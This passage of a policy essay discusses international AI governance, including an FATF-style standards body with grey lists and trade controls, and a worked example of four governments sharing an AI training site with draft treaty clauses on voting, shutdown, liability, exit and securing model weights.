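The standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside evaluation of companies. They could also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process. Trade refusals would cover exports such as chips, cloud services and the most capable models, and imports from companies whose supply chains run through poorly regulated countries. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment, and South Korea memory chips. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already proposed certifying jurisdictions and combining import and export controls.

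The body would learn about private companies from the firms that rent out chips and servers, according to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. These firms would analyse activity on their systems and report violations, as banks report suspicious payments. The firms would have less reason to fear losing customers if every member state had the same requirement. Over time, members could add a global register of computing power. States that complied could receive advanced models, computing capacity and trade agreements.

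Wagman (2026), who spent years designing and evaluating FATF standards, also thinks the FATF is a useful model for AI. She calls it "far from perfect" but says it changed behaviour on a large scale without waiting for a treaty, because a wide coalition made evasion costly.

The main advantage is that rules are much easier to inspect than computers. The body could read American law to find out whether companies have to report AI incidents, without sending inspectors to the companies. But a good law may have a weak regulator. If a country required independent tests but gave its regulator only three employees, assessors could learn little from the law alone about the models companies were training. They would also have to examine enforcement, which takes longer and is easier to dispute.

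The US and China might also score unexpectedly against a standard that made testing before release compulsory. The US executive order of June 2026 would not meet it, because testing under the order is voluntary. China already requires testing for many models and could appear to do better, although its early rules were mainly about controlling information online. A credible standard would have to specify which dangers the tests must cover.

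| | September call | LaForge and Orr | Trager |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | UN members explore an institution | Middle powers agree on a safety agenda | A summit or ministerial declaration |
| Who must meet the standards | Companies and governments | Companies selling in the members' markets | States, through their laws and regulators |
| How others would check | Independent evaluation and unspecified "verification" | Tests before release and independent audits | Public laws and reports from computing providers |
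| Penalty | None stated | Loss of market access | A place on a list and loss of technology trade |

LaForge and Orr use "middle powers" to mean countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. Their plan puts pressure directly on companies, so it could work even if the companies' home governments did nothing. It would not cover a model that a company used internally and never sold.

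### National sovereignty

The US government is the main opponent of international rules. In a September post, Trump wrote that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Lagardien, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he again opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

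Trager's body would meet part of this objection. It would have no inspectors and could not give orders to companies, and each state would pass and enforce its own laws. That makes it easier to reconcile with sovereignty than the treaty proposals that put foreign inspectors in data centres. But a government that had to adopt the standards to keep buying chipmaking equipment would still feel that others were dictating its laws. The United States is in a weak position to reject such conditions in principle, because its own export controls already make technology trade depend on other countries' conduct.

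Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, to encourage them to join, but would not exempt them from the standards. If consensus also applied to the lists, either country could block its own listing. Barring states from voting on their own assessments could prevent this, but it might deter the two countries whose membership matters most.

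Trager thinks the body would be worthwhile without them, because their companies want customers in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. This seems more plausible for sales than for supplies, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military support and would take a large risk by refusing to sell chips or materials to American companies. Refusing to trade might also breach existing trade treaties, which a declaration cannot override.

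### Chinese compliance

Many Americans expect that if their companies slowed down, Chinese ones would continue and take the lead. Trager replies that China would have reasons to join, because membership would make its technology easier to sell abroad. He also points to Trump's statement in November that he and Xi agreed on joint guardrails.

The threat of losing technology is weaker against China because the United States already denies it the most advanced chips. Restoring some chip sales would be a stronger incentive. But Sheehan says the dialogue must not be used to trade safety promises for chips, because a government that acted only to win a concession would not do the safety work properly. Trager's system depends on such exchanges, though it would offer every country the same terms.

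ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions how much Chinese compliance matters. It estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if China could not follow American work closely. One way to follow is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose all such methods save Chinese companies six months. If American companies held back each new model for another six months of testing, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

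If this estimate is right, the United States could require longer testing without waiting for China. That would not make Chinese models safer, and a model six months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Trager accepts that the body he proposes could not stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections. He sees it as preparation for stricter measures and perhaps a treaty organisation later.

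### Countries that did not write the rules

Most jurisdictions that have promised to follow the FATF's standards are not members. An AI body built the same way could list a poor country with no frontier developers simply because the country lacked the staff to write and enforce complicated rules. In finance, even being on the grey list can raise a country's costs and reduce investment.

AI principles have already drawn similar complaints. In Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, a former official who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics recalls that countries had to endorse the OECD's principles to join its AI partnership, although many had no part in writing them. China has announced a 38-country World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing states easier access to AI. Its founding members all belong to China's Belt and Road investment programme.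 A poorer country that felt excluded from one body could turn to the other, and the two might set different standards.

Supporters of the September call can answer that Kenya and South Africa signed it at the start, and that it asks for expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions. LaForge and Orr propose that governments pool research money and share testing facilities. Trager's body would be fairer if it assessed each country only on the risks that country can create. A state with no large data centres might need only incident reporting and export rules, while one that rented out thousands of advanced chips would need the full standards. Poorer countries would also need votes on the standards, because technical help alone would leave them applying rules written by others.

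### Meetings in December 2026 and 2027

The United States and China could next discuss AI at the December summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami. Trump and Xi are likely to meet there for the fourth time in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so they will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.

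Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use it to broker a global AI agreement, although Britain had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. All six major powers that did not sign that call belong to the G20. A G20 declaration could create a standards body, much as the G7 created the FATF, but the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block it.

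Governments will also meet at an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a common safety agenda and red lines for frontier AI before then, which leaves about six months.

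## A worked example: one shared site, four partners

Suppose four governments agree to share one site for training and testing AI models. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The example applies the space station's three layers of agreements to the site, clause by clause, to see where they fail.

State A leads the project, supplies 6,000 chips, and is home to most of the companies that would use the site. C, a bloc of countries with strict AI law, supplies 3,000 chips, and D, A's rival, supplies 1,000. B, an ally of A, has no chips to offer but supplies the building and the power, so the site is on its territory.

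With 10,000 chips, the site is small by 2026 standards, less than half the size of Germany's JUPITER. If the chips were Nvidia H100s running at half their rated speed, the whole site would need about 23 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

### Dividing the chips

The partners first reserve 1,000 chips for common safety tests, much as the station partners set aside power and crew time for upkeep before dividing the rest. If partners had to supply test capacity from their own shares, each would be tempted to supply too little.

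B receives 20% of the remaining 9,000 chips, or 1,800, in return for the building and power. The other three partners divide the last 7,200 in proportion to the chips they supplied.

| | Supplies | Chips it may use | Share of the 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 chips | 4,320 | 48% |
| B | Building and power | 1,800 | 20% |
| C | 3,000 chips | 2,160 | 24% |
| D | 1,000 chips | 720 | 8% |
| Common safety tests | | 1,000 | |

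A, C and D each keep the use of 72% of the chips they supplied. The partners would negotiate B's 20% share. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip, the 10,000 chips cost about $310 million. The chip suppliers receive 80% for supplying them, so 20% is fair for B if the building and power are worth a quarter as much as the chips, or about $78 million.

The division also makes export controls easier to manage. D can take its 720 chips from its own 1,000 and use none of A's hardware. B can take 1,680 from A and 120 from C. That leaves 720 of C's chips and 280 of D's for the safety tests. A would probably not trust D's hardware with an unreleased model, so the testers should use those 280 only for D's own models.

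### Who decides at each phase

The four governments sign a treaty, and their agencies sign a memorandum under it. Below the memorandum, site arrangements each cover one task. For the International Space Station, NASA signed a separate memorandum with each of the other partners. If A did the same here, D's commitments to C would have to go through A, which neither D nor C is likely to want, so all four agencies sign a single memorandum. The drawback is that any agency can hold up an amendment.

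| Phase | Decision | Who decides | Where the rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Purpose, members, first training limit, exit | The four governments, unanimously | Treaty, with the limit in an annex |
| Design | Minimum security level | The four agencies, by consensus | Memorandum |
| Design | Layout and shared equipment | A board that A chairs, with a right of appeal | Memorandum |
| Design | Construction and power supply | B, to the agreed specification | Site arrangement |
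| Development | Division of the chips | The four agencies, by the formula above | Memorandum |
| Development | Training below the limit on a partner's own share | That partner | Treaty |
| Development | Training above the limit | Partners with two-thirds of the shares, and all partners but one | Treaty |
| Operation | Test methods | A test unit with staff from all four | Memorandum |
| Operation | Test dates, cleared staff, format of the logs | The test unit and the model's owner | Site arrangement |
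| Operation | Emergency stop | The site director, whom B appoints | Treaty, with the stop conditions in the memorandum |
| Operation | Release of a model | The owner after testing, or the same vote as for large runs if training exceeded the limit | Treaty |

A chairs the board and runs most daily business. The other partners have a formal say in only a few decisions. Forethought defends the same approach in its "Intelsat for AGI" plan, arguing that an arrangement with limited foreign influence is easier for the lead state to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

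The voting rule for large runs has two conditions because neither is enough alone. Requiring only two-thirds of the shares would let A and B, which hold 68%, overrule C and D. Counting only partners would let B, C and D commit the site to a run that A opposed, although A supplied most of the chips. Under both conditions, A can block a large run alone, and so can any two of the other partners together, but B, C or D cannot block one alone.

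### Five draft clauses

The treaty's clause on data marking might read as follows:

The partner that supplies information marks it open, restricted or secret, and states who may use it and for what. If a test finds a danger listed in the annex, no partner may use a marking or a national law to hide that fact from the other partners' safety officers. The officers may use that fact only for safety. The owner of the model may withhold the method that revealed the danger.

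The memorandum between NASA and ESA has a similar rule for communications. Partners may keep their users' data confidential, but they must share any data needed for safe operation, and recipients may use it only for safety. The draft clause goes further than the station treaty because it overrides national law on one point. A's legislature would have to approve the override, and it is more likely to approve one that covers only a warning than one that covers full test results.

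The second clause covers approval of training:

A partner may train a model on its own share without a vote if the model's total training stays below 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training the same model at other sites counts towards this total. A larger run needs the consent of all but one of the partners, and those who consent must together hold at least two-thirds of the shares.

A could reach the limit in about 54 days using its 4,320 chips at half speed. Without the second sentence, A could train a model at home for a year and bring it to the site for a short final run. The other partners would still need some way to check A's records of training done at home.

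The third clause deals with shutdown:

> The site director stops a run at once if it meets a stop condition or if two partners ask in writing. The stop lasts seven days, and two partners may extend it to 28 days if they give reasons. A run above the limit then needs a new vote to resume. A smaller run resumes unless the stop condition still holds.

On the station, the lead agency makes emergency decisions when there is no time to consult. Here, B appoints the director because B controls the electricity and could stop the site anyway. A false alarm that stopped 6,000 chips for seven days would waste about a million chip-hours, or $2 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

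The fourth clause, on liability, combines the station's waiver with a fund:

The partners waive claims against one another for damage from the joint work, except for deliberate wrongdoing and stolen models or data. They maintain a fund to compensate outsiders harmed by a model trained at the site. The fund pays first, then recovers the money from the model's owner.

The last clause covers exit:

A partner may leave on 12 months' notice. Once it gives notice, it receives warnings of danger but no other restricted or secret information. Its duties on secrecy and liability continue after it leaves. The other partners may buy its chips at their remaining value. If B leaves, it must supply the building and power at cost for three more years.

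B's duty resembles Canada's duty to leave its station equipment usable. B's contribution is even harder to replace, because the others cannot move a data centre and its power supply in a year.

### A forbids B to test a model

A company from A finishes a model at the site that falls below the training limit. The test unit, which includes testers from B, starts a 20-working-day test. On the evening of the fifth day, A's export authority orders the company to deny all foreigners access to the model.

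B's position resembles that of Britain, which has no major AI developer of its own, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The order resembles the American directive of June 2026, which reached Anthropic on a Friday afternoon. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls ended 18 days later.

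An identical order at the shared site would exclude every tester who was not a citizen of A. It would probably also exclude most of the technicians, because the site is in B. A hold from Friday evening to the Tuesday 18 days later would take up 12 of the 15 working days B's testers had left, leaving them three if the company kept its launch date.

If the treaty had copied the station's exception for national law, A would be within its rights. The partners can still limit the harm by naming the testers in the site arrangement and having A license them in advance. The treaty could also bar a model from leaving the site or going on sale while A is keeping a partner's testers out. B would then get its full 20 days, and the company would launch 18 days late, which would give it a strong reason to press its own government for a quick decision.

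The rule should also cover informal requests, such as the White House's September 2026 request that American authorities test new models before British ones did. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes an official who justified the request by saying "they're American companies". A could keep such a policy under the treaty, but doing so would delay its companies' launches.

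This design protects B only as long as A respects the treaty. A could order the company to move the model back to A's territory, and arbitration would come too late to matter. B could respond by refusing to let the weights leave the building, which A would regard as theft. A would therefore probably insist on holding the encryption keys for its companies' models, which would leave B with only a legal claim.

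C would also learn from the dispute. After the June directive, the European Commission said the events underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). A few such orders might persuade C to put its next 3,000 chips at its own site.

### C and D oppose a training run

A now wants to train a much larger model on 6,000 chips for 90 days, which at half speed comes to about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It has 4,320 chips and rents another 1,680 from B. C objects because A has not completed the risk assessment that C's law requires. D objects because it expects A to use the model against it.

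Under the station's rules for operations, A could go ahead, because the chair decides when consensus fails and dissenting partners may hold back only their own equipment. C and D could keep their chips out of the run, but A does not need those chips.

That compromise is reasonable on a station because a partner that rejects a procedure can usually keep it out of its own module. Keeping chips out of a training run gives C and D no such protection. If the model proves good at attacking power grids, their grids are as exposed as anyone's. The right to withhold chips therefore loses most of its value at an AI site, and the partners need a vote on the run itself.

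Under the draft treaty the run fails. A and B have 68% of the shares, which is enough, but they are only two of the four partners. A has three ways forward:

- It can shorten the run. On 6,000 chips it would reach the limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations after 39 days, and below that it needs no vote.
- It can complete the risk assessment and win over C. A, B and C would have 92% of the shares, and D could not stop them.
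- It can train the model at home.

The second outcome is the best argument for the rule. C's objection is specific and A can meet it, while D cannot stop a run merely because it is a rival. But the third option seriously weakens the design, because A has larger data centres at home that it can use when it loses an argument. Among the space station partners, only Russia had another station to use, and it kept that station, Mir, in orbit only until 2001. The partners could prevent this by applying the training limit to every site on their territory, as Forethought's draft treaty does. They would then have to inspect one another's data centres, and the shared site would be the smaller part of the agreement.

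### D withdraws after receiving test results

The test unit finds that one of A's models can discover flaws in the software that controls power stations. The unit warns all four safety officers, as the data clause requires. Ten days later, D gives notice that it is leaving.

D's duty of secrecy continues, as a departing partner's would under the station treaty. But the other partners have little chance of proving that D used what it knows, so they can only protect themselves by limiting in advance how much it learns. D's officer knows that the model has this ability but has not seen the prompts, the flaws or the weights. The test unit gives the details of each flaw only to the people who can repair it. Any of D's testers who worked on the model used machines from which they could not copy files.

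The warning alone is still useful to D because it shows that a model of roughly this size can do the job, which could save D months of trying less promising methods. After this, A will want to exclude D from warnings, but a partner that receives no warnings has little reason to stay or to report dangers in its own models. The partners have to accept some leakage if they include a rival.

D's departure also changes the shares. The simplest outcome is that the others buy its 1,000 chips. If D takes them instead, after the other partners have watched it wipe the storage, 9,000 remain. With 1,000 still reserved for tests, the formula gives:

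| | With D | Without D | Change in chips | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,320 | 4,267 | −53 | 53.3% |
| B | 1,800 | 1,600 | −200 | 20% |
| C | 2,160 | 2,133 | −27 | 26.7% |

D had supplied 280 more chips than it used. Although B had no part in the quarrel, it bears most of that loss because its allocation is a percentage of what the others contribute. B should ask for a guaranteed minimum in the first negotiation.

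C loses something more important, the ability to block a large run by voting with D. "All partners but one" now means two of three, so A and B, which hold 73.3% of the shares, can approve a large run without C. The treaty could require unanimity whenever only three partners remain, but each would then have a veto. C might prefer that to being permanently outvoted, but A probably would not.

### What does not carry over from the station

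A partner that leaves an AI site might take a copy of the weights, whereas one that leaves the station cannot take a copy of another partner's module. The partners could reduce this risk by keeping the weights in one sealed section and letting everyone use the model remotely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes this option and an alternative, in which licensed organisations in each partner state hold the model and serve their own users. The alternative would be faster for users, but thieves could target any of the four copies.

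RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for the sealed section that is meant to resist attacks by the most capable states. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and uses data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. It covers only the running of finished models, so training would need its own protection.

Limiting the speed of the outgoing line would also make the model's weights harder to steal. If the weights fill a terabyte and the line carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need 116 days to send them out, or somewhat less after compressing them. The same line could carry about 16,000 words of answers a second, enough for some 300 AI agents writing 50 words a second each, but far too little for a commercial service. The partners would therefore pay for a model that they could never have a copy of and could use only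 on a small scale.

The second difference is ownership. Governments or their agencies own nearly all of the station, while companies produce over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI. A treaty does not bind those companies directly. The partners at the AI site could write the duties on testing, shutdown and release into their contracts with companies, as the station partners do with the liability waiver. They could then refuse chips to any company that did not sign.

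Some developers might accept this. In its June statement, Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. But a company that dislikes the terms can rent chips elsewhere, so the site would have to offer cheaper computing than its competitors. A's government would either subsidise the lower price or impose the same duties on data centres at home, which its companies would resist.

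The waiver covers claims among the partners but does not compensate outsiders, such as a hospital whose records an AI agent has destroyed. No treaty like the 1972 Liability Convention covers damage from AI, so the draft clause creates a fund. If the partners paid in $1 billion according to their shares, A would owe $480 million, C $240 million, B $200 million and D $80 million. B would pay for harm from models it did not train, at least until the fund recovered the money. A serious accident could also cost far more than $1 billion, and victims would often struggle to prove which model had harmed them.

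The last difference is speed. The station treaty, in the text published by the Government of Canada, has the partners meet every three years to review their cooperation. Stanford HAI reports that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Over three years that is a factor of 36:

3.3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 36

A limit that covered only the largest runs when the partners signed would cover ordinary ones by the first review. If the agencies reviewed the limit every six months, the factor between reviews would be about 1.8. The treaty could let them change the annex by the same vote they use for large runs. But A alone could then block any reduction, and legislatures would lose control over the most important number in the agreement.

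Individual models change even faster. ITPro reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks apart. A test of 20 working days takes four weeks, so a unit that started testing one model at its release would still be testing it when the next appeared. The unit would do better to follow each model throughout training and repeat only the tests that a change might affect. That requires permanent staff with deep access to company secrets, and companies would demand stricter vetting of testers from D.

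The hardware will change too. Suppose A adds 10,000 chips, B doubles the power supply, and the partners still reserve a tenth of the total for tests. C and D keep their 2,160 and 720 chips, but A's share of the votes rises from 48% to 64%, while C's falls from 24% to 12% and D's from 8% to 4%. A would then be less than three percentage points short of two-thirds, and only the rule based on the number of partners would protect the others. The partners could fix the voting shares in the treaty, so that new chips brought more computing time but no more votes, but A would then have less reason to put its newest chips in the shared site.
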